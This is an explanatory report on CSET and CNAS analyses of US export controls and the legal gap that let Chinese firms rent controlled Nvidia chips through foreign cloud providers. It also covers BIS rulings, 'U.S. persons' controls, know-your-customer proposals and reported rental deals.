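# CSET's "Controlling Access to Compute via the Cloud" and the Export-Control Gap for Rented AI Chips

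## Why renting a chip was not an export

Since 7 October 2022, US export controls have required companies to obtain a government licence before shipping the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. For their first four years, the controls governed the movement of chips but largely did not restrict the rental of computing time on them. In 2023 two Washington research organisations, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), published a two-part analysis of why the law worked this way and whether the government should change it.

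US rules bar Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, from buying Nvidia's best chips. Yet both have trained their leading AI models on high-end Nvidia chips by leasing computing power from non-Chinese operators in Singapore and Malaysia, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*. Osawa and Holmes, in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips*, reported that Google and Microsoft were also offering Chinese customers Nvidia-powered servers in data centres outside China. Asia Financial, citing a Reuters investigation of tender documents, reported that Shenzhen University paid only 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) for an Amazon Web Services account with access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, which it obtained through an intermediary.

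Cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power over the internet. In infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the form relevant here, the provider supplies the machines and the customer brings its own programs and data. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) uses the term interchangeably with cloud computing. Remote access means using a chip over a network from another place, without owning or receiving it. For example, a customer in Shenzhen can send data and instructions to a data centre in Malaysia and get back the results, perhaps as a trained AI model, while the chips that do the arithmetic stay in Malaysia.

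### What the October 2022 controls covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. In October 2022, BIS added advanced computing chips (classified as 3A090), computers containing them (4A090) and equipment for making semiconductors to the controlled items. Exporters now needed a licence to send China chips such as Nvidia's A100, then the standard processor for training large AI models. BIS revised the rule a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

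Three events can bring such a chip under the EAR: an export from the United States, a re-export from one foreign country to another, or a transfer within a foreign country. Each involves someone sending or handing over the chip. A data centre in China therefore could not legally receive new controlled chips, even if an American company owned it, and had to rely on chips bought before October 2022 or smuggled in afterwards. A data centre in Malaysia could buy them freely under the 2022 rule, which did not address who logged in to the data centre later.

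BIS can base a licence requirement on the type of item and its destination, the use someone will make of the item, or the person who will receive it. The Entity List, a blacklist of organisations to which suppliers may not send specified goods without a licence, uses the third method. "Controlling Access to Compute via the Cloud" observes that all of these requirements apply only to physical goods, software and technology. If a transaction involves no such item, they do not apply, no matter how dangerous the customer is or what the customer intends. The only remaining tool in the EAR was the "U.S. persons" control, which limits what American citizens, residents and companies may knowingly support even when they ship nothing. Most of the paper concerns how far that control could reach.

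### The advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014

The exemption for cloud computing came from an earlier advisory opinion, not from the October 2022 rule. An advisory opinion is a letter in which BIS applies the regulations to the facts an enquirer has described. In October 2008 someone asked BIS whether companies that sold computing capacity over the internet came under the EAR. BIS (2009) replied on 13 January that the service is not subject to the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. But a provider that sends the customer controlled software for reaching the service has exported that software, and non-public manuals or technical help also come under the regulations. Providers also had to follow the "U.S. persons" rules of the time, which required a licence if they knew that their service would directly assist work on chemical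 or biological weapons, or on missiles in certain countries. The EAR's definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability.

CSET's "Controlling Access to Compute via the Cloud" summarises BIS's position as treating the customer, not the cloud provider, as the exporter. BIS's letter addressed who exports the data when a customer's computation produces data that then leave the United States. Under the EAR, an exporter is a person in the United States with the authority to control the sending of items abroad, and that authority belongs to a party that draws the primary benefit from the transaction. BIS concluded that the customer received that benefit, so the provider was not the exporter. But the agency added that because the customer was abroad, it "cannot be the exporter" either. The export therefore had no exporter unless the provider was acting as a foreign customer's agent.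 CSET's simplification does not affect its argument, since the cloud provider needs no licence on either wording.

Another of the letter's five answers concerned a rule on remote use that was already in the EAR in 2009. Under License Exception APP, companies could ship certain computers abroad without an individual licence, provided that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not gain access to them, whether physically or "computationally". BIS accepted that this condition still applied when a computer's owner used it to provide a service outside the EAR. But it excused cloud providers where a customer might use many machines at once and nobody could tell which ones. China was not among the five countries, so the condition would not have closed the later gap. BIS's answer does show that it could restrict remote access through controls on the hardware, and that it held back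 in the case of clouds for practical reasons. Those reasons hardly apply when a company rents a whole hall of chips for months, since the provider can tell which machines it is using. BIS eventually returned to hardware controls in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

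The enquirer had also asked whether a provider must find out its customers' nationality. BIS said no, because the service was outside the EAR. Fourteen years later, *Controlling Access to Compute via the Cloud* found that providers still had no duty to collect information on where their customers were or which chips those customers could use. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, borrowed from banking, would require a provider to establish who its customers are and where they are based. Microsoft had already proposed such rules for AI computing when *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended that the US government adopt them.

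On 11 January 2011, BIS issued a second letter on cloud computing, this one about "deemed exports". Under the EAR, a company that reveals controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's country. BIS concluded that cloud providers did not become deemed exporters by employing foreign engineers to run their systems, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2011). The firm noted that the two letters covered only a limited range of situations and put the burden of compliance on the user. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) called the logic of the first letter "a bit at odds" with normal export principles and the outcome of the second inconclusive.

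The third opinion, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), applied to software the reasoning already applied to computing capacity. The enquirer described an online shop whose customers used programs on the seller's server without downloading them. BIS found no export of software, because the foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back while the program stays on the server. Even a foreign government could use certain encryption software this way without a licence, although it might have needed one to receive a copy. DeButts (2014), a commentator on technology law, thought the opinion completed the guidance on how companies could lawfully sell cloud services across borders. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the letters established that remote use of software on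 a US server was not an export so long as the foreign user could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

In 2009 BIS called the provision of computing capacity a service and based its answer on that. *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), therefore goes too far in saying that BIS avoided classifying cloud computing as either a good or a service. But the paper also calls the agency's approach indefinite, and the position was indeed provisional. BIS had stated it in letters about particular facts, and warned in the first that different facts might lead to different obligations. One of the facts in 2009 was that the provider could not see what application its customer was running. None of the three enquiries concerned chips that the government had controlled because of what they could do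 for a foreign military's AI. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), is careful to say only that US controls "do not clearly reach" rented computing power.

### The press report and the CSET posts

The Financial Times drew wide attention to the gap in March 2023, when it reported that iFlytek, a state-backed voice recognition company that Washington had blacklisted in 2019, had been renting access to A100 chips, according to two of its staff. Slashdot's *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls* reproduces the opening of the story. The newspaper also reported that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company under US sanctions, had bought chips through subsidiaries. OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Circumvent US Chip Export Controls via Third Parties* (2023), a 9 March entry in a database of AI incidents, includes an AI-generated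 summary that describes both companies' conduct as a violation of export control law. On BIS's reading of its own regulations, the renting was not a violation, because iFlytek's place on the Entity List restricted what suppliers could ship to it, and a cloud provider renting it access to chips did not ship it anything.

CSET and CNAS published their first response on 16 May 2023, as CNAS's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023) records. Part I begins from "a recent media report" about a "problematic actor" in China, without identifying either. The report was most likely the iFlytek story, and CSET's researchers linked to the Financial Times when they returned to the subject in 2024. They wrote that the report offered no evidence that the cloud provider was based outside China. A provider inside China would have been renting out chips from the old stock or from smugglers,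 which is a different problem from the use of data centres abroad. Their caution seems reasonable, since the newspaper had also found a cloud company in Shenzhen offering A100s. They were concerned that Chinese firms might commonly turn to overseas clouds in the future if export controls opened a large enough gap between the chips available in China and those available elsewhere.

CSET research analyst Hanna Dohmen, data research analyst Jacob Feldgoise and researcher Emily S. Weinstein wrote the analysis with Tim Fist, a fellow in the Technology and National Security Program at CNAS. Part II followed in mid-2023, with a note on Chinese data rules as of June. Both parts are short posts that use flowcharts to work out, step by step, whether US law gives BIS any authority over hypothetical cloud providers from different countries. Part I examines the goal of keeping all users in China from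 accessing controlled chips through the cloud. Part II examines the goal of denying China's military, security and intelligence bodies any cloud service, whether it runs on advanced chips or ordinary ones.

"Controlling Access to Compute via the Cloud" advised against a broad control on cloud services for Chinese entities, because it did not appear feasible and might do harm. It qualified this advice with the phrase "as controls stand now", and Part II added that narrower measures against particular Chinese organisations might work better. It also named two larger changes without evaluating either in detail. One was to make IaaS directly controllable under the EAR, which would have removed the premise BIS had worked from since 2009. The other was to impose KYC rules on cloud providers. Both posts left these options to a forthcoming study by CSET and CNAS.

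That study does not seem to have appeared. In July 2026, CSET's page of Dohmen's publications listed both posts and a good deal of later work on chips and China, but no joint study of cloud controls with CNAS. The collaborators wrote about parts of the subject separately. In October 2023 BIS asked the public how it should deal with IaaS, and Dohmen and Feldgoise submitted a formal comment on 17 January 2024. They later filed another on a proposed Commerce Department rule for cloud providers. Fist (2024) analysed the same proposal on his own in the newsletter ChinaTalk.

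The January comment is the fullest statement of CSET's position. CSET (2024) again advised against restricting US companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers, this time supporting the advice with an estimate of the problem's size and an account of the drawbacks of restrictions. Dohmen and Feldgoise also addressed BIS's broader question of how to monitor the training of large AI models by anyone, Chinese or not. They restated BIS's legal position and linked to the 2009 letter, but added the qualifier "without further changes" to the 2023 wording that cloud access was not subject to the EAR. They did not explore what those changes might be. In describing how BIS could restrict Chinese access, they assumed it would use its current authorities, which again meant the "U.S. persons" controls.

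## The two goals CSET examined, and the limits of "U.S. persons" controls

Because BIS treated renting chips as a service, CSET concluded in two posts that the agency could restrict rentals only by regulating the Americans who took part in them. CSET called these people "the only legal hook" in the EAR. It then worked out how far BIS could restrict rentals this way, which depends on who is selling, who is buying and what the seller knows.

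### Whom the control covers and what it forbids

BIS first restricted the activities of Americans in 1991, to stop them from helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons. The restriction applies even when the help includes nothing subject to the EAR. For example, an American engineer needs a licence to repair foreign-made equipment for a missile programme in one of the listed countries. In 2018 Congress authorised similar controls on support for foreign military intelligence services. BIS brought them into force in March 2021 through *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021).

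The term "U.S. persons" covers citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies incorporated in the United States, and anyone located in the country. It also covers an American company's foreign branches, which are legally part of the company, but not foreign subsidiaries set up as separate legal entities. American employees, managers and directors of a subsidiary are still covered as individuals. If an American cloud provider sold through a separate company in Singapore, BIS could not use this control against the Singapore company, but that company's American sales director would need a licence for any deal the control covers.

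U.S. persons may not "support" a restricted activity without a licence. *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, in the eCFR, the government's online text of the regulation, defines the term as of August 2026. Most of the definition concerns moving goods between or within foreign countries, but the part relevant to cloud computing covers performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows "may assist or benefit" a restricted use or user. The seller need only know that the service may help, not that it will. Since the EAR counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, a salesperson with strong reason to suspect that a customer is working on missiles cannot escape liability by declining to ask, though one with no such reason would not be liable.

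BIS can also announce, to one company or to the public, that a whole class of activity needs a licence because it "could involve" support for a restricted use. In October 2022 it used this power on chip manufacturing. Americans now need a licence to ship or service certain equipment that they know will go to advanced chip factories in China, even if the equipment is foreign-made and outside the EAR. BIS justified the requirement by the risk of contributing to weapons of mass destruction, but it does not have to show that any particular factory is connected to weapons.

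### What BIS could already do and what it had not tried

Goal 1, keeping controlled chips from every user in China, depends on where the customer is and which chip they use, not on who they are. CSET took this goal from the reasoning behind the October 2022 controls, which treated any advanced chip in China as likely to end up being used by the military.

Goal 2 was to stop American cloud providers from supporting China's military, security and intelligence work with chips of any kind. CSET's examples were the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and companies complicit in the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. A commercial start-up in Shanghai that rents H100s to train a chatbot would fall under Goal 1 only, while a PLA supply office that rents ordinary servers for payroll would fall under Goal 2 only.

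In 2023 no rule on rentals directly served Goal 1. Existing rules went a small way towards Goal 2, because U.S. persons already needed a licence to support work on weapons of mass destruction or a "military-intelligence" user. The military-intelligence category is narrow. It includes, for example, the Intelligence Bureau of the PLA's Joint Staff Department, but not the PLA as a whole. CSET's January 2024 comment leaves this category out, listing only weapons of mass destruction and chip manufacturing as covered by the U.S. persons control at the time.

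Congress had by then given BIS a much broader power. The defence authorisation act of December 2022 amended the export control statute to let BIS regulate what U.S. persons do in relation to "specific foreign military, security, or intelligence services". CSET regarded this as clear authority for Goal 2, even where the service involves no item under the EAR, but BIS had not yet written any rules under it. BIS later described the statute as *directing* the President to impose such controls, which makes it harder to explain the delay as a choice the law left open.

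CSET was less sure about Goal 1, and wrote that BIS "arguably" had the authority. In a note to Part I, it suggested that an amendment might let BIS require a licence whenever a U.S. person supports the development, production, operation or repair of any item in China or by China, if that support uses a controlled chip. CSET thought the December 2022 act strengthened the case, but the act concerns military, security and intelligence services, which do not include a Chinese online retailer. CSET seems to concede this in Part II, but did not reconcile it with Part I. It wrote in Part II that controlling Americans' services to Chinese customers outside the listed categories would be beyond both the goal and "U.S. authorities".

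BIS could announce that renting advanced AI chips to anyone in China could involve support for weapons of mass destruction, as it did in its chip manufacturing controls for equipment sent to chip factories. This would stretch a power that Congress and the White House had framed around weapons, and it could be challenged on that ground. IAPS has since argued that Congress should clarify BIS's authority over remote access.

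### Four hypothetical data centres

CSET tested the two goals on data centres that differed in ownership and location. In Part I, it applied Goal 1 to an American-owned centre in China and a Chinese-owned centre in the United States. In Part II, it applied Goal 2 to a Chinese-owned centre in China and a French-owned centre in Indonesia. The table gives the legal position as CSET saw it in mid-2023.

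| Data centre | Rules in force | Authority BIS had not used | Beyond the "U.S. persons" control |
|---|---|---|---|
| American-owned, in China (Goal 1) | New controlled chips need a licence; renting out older ones does not | Arguably, a licence requirement for U.S. persons involved in the rental | Rentals by a Chinese partner or separate subsidiary with no U.S. persons involved |
| Chinese-owned, in the United States (Goal 1) | None on buying the chips or renting them out | Arguably, a licence requirement for a US sales team, or for US staff who know who the customer is | Sales from abroad with no U.S. persons involved |
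| Chinese-owned, in China (Goal 2) | U.S. persons on the staff need a licence to support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction | The same requirement for all military, security and intelligence services | Any sale without U.S. persons |
| French-owned, in Indonesia (Goal 2) | As for the Chinese-owned centre in China | As for the Chinese-owned centre in China | Any sale without U.S. persons |

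An American-owned data centre could make a sale in which no U.S. person takes part, because Chinese law requires foreign cloud companies to work through a local operating partner and, as far as CSET knew, Amazon and Microsoft also used subsidiaries based in China. Whether BIS has jurisdiction then depends on contracts that outsiders cannot read. If the sales operation in China most resembles a branch, BIS can treat it as the American company itself. Otherwise, BIS has to look for individual Americans involved in the sale.

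The Chinese-owned centre in the United States raises almost the opposite problem. CSET imagined an Alibaba data centre in Virginia or a Tencent one in San Francisco, which could buy the best Nvidia chips without a licence because nobody would be exporting them. Any company located in the United States is a U.S. person, so jurisdiction is easy to establish. It is harder to show knowledge, because the technicians in Virginia are unlikely to know who is using the machines if a sales team in China signs up the customers. CSET thought Chinese customers might come to prefer this type of provider, because Chinese law would probably still apply to it abroad.

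In October 2023, BIS changed the rules for Chinese-owned data centres by requiring a licence to send controlled chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. CSET welcomed the change because it addressed the most worrying route. However, the change does not clearly cover the Virginia example, because the licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, not to a sale from one American address to another.

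In CSET's first example for Goal 2, an American employed by Baidu's cloud business in Beijing would need a licence to knowingly serve the PLA's Intelligence Bureau. In the second, an American at the French provider OVHcloud would need one if they knew that a customer was using its service to develop nuclear explosives in China. CSET concluded that without such an employee, the United States had no control over either data centre, though Indonesia might have its own rules. Both examples go beyond Goal 2 as CSET worded it, which mentions only US cloud providers, but they show that the "U.S. persons" control can do little about other providers.

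### The July 2024 proposal

BIS moved towards Goal 2 a year after the posts, when it issued two proposed rules on 25 July 2024. Covington's *U.S. Departments of Commerce and State Issue Proposed Rules* (2024) summarises both. One dealt with foreign security services. The other, BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), dealt with military and intelligence users and drew expressly on the December 2022 act.

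The second proposal would have required U.S. persons to get a licence before supporting any "military end user" of Macau or a country in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The term would have covered armed forces, as well as private companies, mercenaries and irregular forces doing the same work. A separate provision covered help with military production. The proposal also dropped the word "military" from "military-intelligence end user", so that control would have extended to civilian spy agencies and the private companies working for them. The intelligence control would have applied to 45 countries, including China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. BIS would have reviewed applications involving China with a presumption of denial.

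For intelligence users, BIS's examples included information technology services that support "ordinary business activities". Renting servers to a spy agency for its email would seem to fit, although none of the examples named cloud computing. The examples for military users concerned buying and repairing equipment, but the existing definition of support, which includes any service, would still have applied to those users.

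BIS also proposed a way to make some military customers easier to recognise. To identify "military-support end users", companies whose work assists military uses, a U.S. person would only have had to check the Entity List for a particular footnote. But the restriction on helping a listed company covered only activities involving the items named in its entry, or their foreign equivalents, so it is unclear whether it would have covered renting computing time to that company. For armed forces and military production, U.S. persons would still have had to investigate unlisted customers themselves. Sidley's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes Expansive New U.S. Person Controls* (2024) predicted that the due diligence burden would rise.

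The proposal was not in force two years later. In August 2026 the regulation still covered only military-intelligence users, according to the eCFR text, and the definition of support had not moved to where BIS had planned to put it. BIS had also meant to merge its Military End-User List into the Entity List, but its September 2025 rule on affiliates referred to both lists, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). In November 2026 BIS gave section number 744.24, which it had reserved for intelligence users, to its new rule on remote access. Nearly four years after Congress granted the authority, BIS had still not used it as CSET had outlined.

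### Where the control falls short

Even a complete set of rules would have had weaknesses, most of which CSET listed. A foreign cloud provider, unlike an American one, can legally avoid the control by taking Americans off its China sales team. No other country has an equivalent of the "U.S. persons" control, so France could not stop a French employee of OVHcloud from making a sale that an American colleague had to refuse. Allies would have to change their laws to adopt such a control, and CSET added that they might not agree with the United States about which Chinese organisations take part in military or security work.

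The chip manufacturing rules point to a further weakness that CSET did not raise. They exempt individual Americans who work for companies that are headquartered in the United States or certain close partner countries and are not majority Chinese-owned. If BIS copied this exemption into a control on cloud services, Americans at a French provider could continue as before, and BIS would lose its basis for control in the Indonesian example. Without the exemption, American staff would become a legal liability for the same allied companies.

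The knowledge requirement is a problem under either goal, because cloud providers had no duty to check their customers. CSET pointed out that if BIS had imposed a control immediately, a provider would have been liable only if BIS later discovered that the provider had known about a forbidden sale. This gives providers little reason to look closely. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* notes that providers still have no binding obligation to verify customers, though they probably collect some information, particularly from the largest ones. A customer that rents thousands of chips for months negotiates a contract, and the provider's staff very likely learn something about the customer in the process. The knowledge problem is therefore likely to be worst for small accounts and for customers who buy through intermediaries.

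Providers had no such duty because their service was outside the EAR, but a "U.S. persons" control can impose one. In its chip manufacturing rules, BIS tells U.S. persons to research the factory they are supplying and to follow its know-your-customer guidance, even though the equipment they handle is outside the EAR. BIS could attach similar instructions to a control on cloud services.

Chinese customers could also buy or rent more chips that fall below the control thresholds. Four chips that each have a quarter of a controlled chip's processing performance match it in total, though they use more electricity and lose time exchanging data. This weakens Goal 1 but not Goal 2, which covers chips of every kind. The ban on shipping chips has the same weakness, so this is hardly an argument against cloud controls in particular. CSET thought that monitoring how Chinese customers use the cloud might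 help officials write more targeted controls instead of banning more types of chip. Heim and Egan went further in their December 2023 comment to BIS, arguing that cloud services allow more flexible and precise controls than physical chips do and recommending that the government use this advantage. The two positions are partly compatible. A provider can cut off one customer and keep serving others, which is impossible with chips already sold, but US law gives BIS authority over only some providers.

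Goal 2 is complicated by military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology and resources between civilian industry and the armed forces. CSET wrote that under this policy it is "nearly impossible" to be confident that any Chinese organisation is purely commercial. This uncertainty is the main argument for Goal 1, since a control on everyone in China does not require providers to distinguish military users from civilian ones. However, Goal 1 has a weaker legal basis than Goal 2, which is on firm legal ground.

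In its January 2024 comment, CSET restated Goal 2. BIS could stop any organisation on the Entity List, or any military end user, from renting chips of any kind outside China. This version is more workable because a provider can check a name against a list. It would have covered iFlytek's rentals if the provider was American and outside China, but it would miss front companies that are not on the list. It also raises the question of BIS's authority again, because a company can be on the Entity List without being part of any military, security or intelligence service.

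### Whether Americans were the only hook

CSET's conclusion does not quite follow from its premises. End-use controls apply only to goods, software and technology, but an AI chip is a good, and renting it out is one possible use of it. BIS can therefore make the licence for shipping a chip to a data centre depend on who will use the data centre. BIS would be regulating the shipment, so it could keep its view that the rental itself is a service.

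This idea predates 2023. In 2009, License Exception APP already made some computer shipments depend on who could use the machines remotely. The October 2023 rule on Chinese-headquartered companies also worked by controlling shipments, and CSET praised it for closing off a route to cloud access. Yet in the same January 2024 comment, CSET maintains that if a provider is not American and no U.S. persons are involved, the United States has "no ability to control" the services the provider's data centres provide. By then CSET had described a chip control that limited what some foreign providers could offer, but it did not revise its general claim.

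The claim is easier to defend if read narrowly. CSET asked how BIS could control the provision of cloud services, and a condition on hardware controls something else, even if it has much the same effect. But the flowcharts go further. They end with the United States having no control over a French data centre in Indonesia, even though that data centre would need chips from Nvidia. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule that controls the hardware. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that whether a shipment needs a licence depends on what the exporter knows, at the time of the transaction, about who will use the data centre. It does not matter whether the data centre employs any Americans. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS narrowed its old position on cloud services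 but did not entirely overturn it.

The "U.S. persons" control is still the only one BIS could use in several of the situations CSET considered. A data centre in Virginia can receive its chips without any export, so BIS has no shipment on which to impose a condition. Baidu's data centre in Beijing already cannot lawfully obtain new controlled chips, and a further condition on shipments would not affect older or smuggled chips it might rent out. The 2026 rule also does not address most of Goal 2, because it covers advanced chips and large volumes of computing power, and a military office that rents a few ordinary servers uses neither.

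## Whether cloud controls are worth their cost, and the customer checks they need

CSET objected to a broad control on cloud services partly because the legal authority for it was weak. In the January 2024 comment to BIS, Dohmen and Feldgoise also argued that the drawbacks of restricting American providers' rentals to Chinese customers would outweigh the benefits, even where BIS had the power to restrict them.

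### The case against controls

CSET found little public evidence that organisations in China were using foreign clouds to train frontier models, the most capable AI models of the time. It suggested that renting abroad might cost too much and that Chinese rules on sending data out of the country might discourage it. The October 2023 headquarters test had already covered Chinese-owned data centres abroad. CSET thought the number of Chinese organisations seeking controlled chips through American providers was "likely minimal", as long as the chips available in China were not far behind those available elsewhere.

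China's Data Security Law requires a company that handles "important data" to pass a government security review before sending it abroad, whoever owns the foreign data centre. Chinese ministries had yet to define which data were important, and CSET knew of no clear cases in practice. It expected the reviews to become more common and the law to keep companies tied to the PLA off foreign clouds in most circumstances. But it conceded that the regulator might approve transfers that served China's AI ambitions and contained no military secrets. Sending a chatbot's training data abroad would seem to qualify if the data were mostly public web text, so the law was probably always a weaker barrier for commercial AI developers than for the army.

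Microsoft, Amazon and Google together held about two-thirds of the cloud computing market in the first quarter of 2023. CSET warned that if only the United States restricted its providers, foreign competitors could take over their Chinese customers. Its example was Yotta, an Indian company that had ordered 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for delivery by July 2024 and planned to order another 16,000 by March 2025. Exporters did not need a licence to ship the chips to India. CSET thought such companies were not a serious short-term threat to the American providers but might become one.

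The market-share figure covers all cloud computing, so it does not show how much AI computing the American companies sold to Chinese customers, which is the business they stood to lose. Yotta also depends on Nvidia for its chips, so BIS could regulate it by placing conditions on chip shipments. The example is therefore a better argument against the particular control CSET had in mind than against cloud controls in general.

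CSET also worried that a control would help Chinese chipmakers. Chinese developers who could not rent Nvidia chips abroad would buy more domestic ones, and the larger group of users would help Chinese companies improve their chips and develop software for them. This conflicts with the argument about Yotta, because developers who can move to an Indian provider have little need of Chinese chips. Both effects could occur to some extent, but a larger shift to Indian providers would mean a smaller shift to Chinese chips.

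Chinese chipmakers were already winning large orders while foreign clouds remained open. Five months before BIS restricted remote access, Chen (2026), in *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker*, described a reported plan by ByteDance to buy at least 50,000 chips from Iluvatar CoreX of Shanghai. Those chips are for inference (running a finished model), so they do not directly replace the chips ByteDance rents for training. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, adds that Beijing has been requiring technology companies to use more domestic chips. A cloud control might speed up the shift to domestic chips, but it would not be the cause.

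The last drawback CSET listed was that Washington would lose a source of information about what Chinese AI developers were doing if American providers stopped serving them. CSET suggested that BIS could instead require providers to report how much Chinese customers used controlled chips. Tan points out that US intelligence agencies can already collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. But Tan also suspects that Chinese companies prefer data centres in third countries for this reason, which would leave Washington with the least information about the places where those companies rent the most computing power.

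Tan raises two drawbacks that CSET did not. The first is retaliation. When the United States extended its export controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, and the two sides then suspended their measures for a year. The second is that the United States can cut off cloud access only once, and can no longer threaten to do so afterward.

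CSET accepted that if the problem was small, a control would at first have small costs as well as small benefits. That is a reason to wait, but hardly one to leave the gap open permanently. Dohmen and Feldgoise repeated CSET's 2023 warning that rentals could grow as the chip gap widened, because training a model of a given size might become much cheaper and faster abroad than in China. The growth would depend on how strict China's data rules were and how well US export controls limited the chips available in China. The comment does not specify the level of rentals at which a control would be worth its cost.

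### The case for controlling use instead of sales

Heim and Egan had answered the same BIS request a month earlier. They also opposed a blanket ban, for some of the same reasons, but they saw the cloud as an opportunity for regulators. A company that sells a chip can check the first buyer, but has little influence over later owners and none over what they compute. Buyers can also combine small lots of exported chips into a cluster large enough to matter. A cloud provider keeps the chips, so it can check a customer's identity repeatedly, see from billing records how much computing the customer uses, and end the service at any time.

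Heim and Egan proposed know-your-customer (KYC) checks for customers whose training runs exceed 10^26 operations, a threshold taken from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. They calculated that such a run would cost at least $350 million on H100 chips, assuming a price of $5 per chip-hour and chips running at 40% of peak speed. The run would take about 70 million chip-hours, or some 48,000 chips running for 60 days. Very few customers could pay for this, so the checks would burden few companies. A provider would set warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off any customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks.

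Under the proposed scheme, American providers could not sell computing above the threshold to companies on the Entity List, but could still sell it to other Chinese customers. The Commerce Department would collect figures every six months on how much computing they sold to each region, so that it would notice a sudden rise in smaller Chinese rentals. To catch customers who split a large job among several providers, the providers would compare lists of their near-threshold customers using a cryptographic method that reveals only the names the lists have in common.

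"Controlling Access to Compute via the Cloud" advised against restricting whole countries' access yet, arguing that the models of 2023 had not shown risks serious enough to justify it. American developers would probably build the next generation of models first, and the executive order required them to report safety test results to the government. If the tests revealed a danger, the government could quickly restrict access.

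Cutting off a cloud customer prevents its next training run, but the customer keeps the model it has already trained. The US government would therefore have to recognise the danger before a Chinese developer finished training, and it lost one way to do that when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025.

Heim and Egan took the risk of losing customers to foreign providers as seriously as CSET did, and recommended a common know-your-customer (KYC) scheme with allies. They noted that the United States could press some governments and companies to join by threatening to withhold chips, though they thought a scheme based on goodwill would work better. CSET did not consider this kind of pressure in its comment.

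### How large the rentals became

Much more evidence of Chinese rentals has appeared since the two comments. The table's INF Tech and Tencent figures come from Tan, and its Apex Enterprise Solutions figure comes from a Reuters article on AsiaOne, *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026).

| Customer | Provider or place | Reported size | What the reports establish |
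|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University (reported 2024) | Amazon, through an intermediary | About $28,000 | A purchase recorded in tender documents |
| INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up (reported November 2025) | A data centre in Indonesia | About 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips | Remote use to train financial and scientific AI systems |
| Tencent (December 2025) | A Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips for $1.2 billion | A deal for access |
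| Alibaba and ByteDance (reported by 2026) | Data centres in Southeast Asia | No chip count | Training of their leading models |
| Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary (reported November 2026) | Megaspeed and other companies in Southeast Asia | About $4.2 billion paid in advance | Payment for capacity, according to one unnamed person; not actual use |

The Shenzhen University purchase shows how easily a customer could get access, but it was tiny. At Heim and Egan's price of $5 per chip-hour, $28,000 rents one eight-chip server for about a month. Tan counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations that "sought" restricted US technology through foreign clouds, though not all of them necessarily obtained it. Tan also questions whether individual renters have enough computing power to matter, because INF Tech's 2,300 chips could adapt an existing frontier model but were far too few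 to train a new one. This doubt applies much less to Tencent.

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that became an official Nvidia partner in November 2023, may be the largest case and is certainly the least clear. One question is whether Chinese companies rented its chips. US rules did not fully restrict such rentals until November 2026. The other question is whether Megaspeed helped chips reach China, which would have been illegal without a licence.

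Reuters obtained internal Megaspeed records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. The contracts, for Nvidia hardware subject to the controls, total $13.3 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. The total includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, as The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) explains, so it does not measure sales or chips delivered. Two entries from March 2025 describe refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and $1.52 billion for another 440. Both amended an existing agreement to supply computing power until March 2028.

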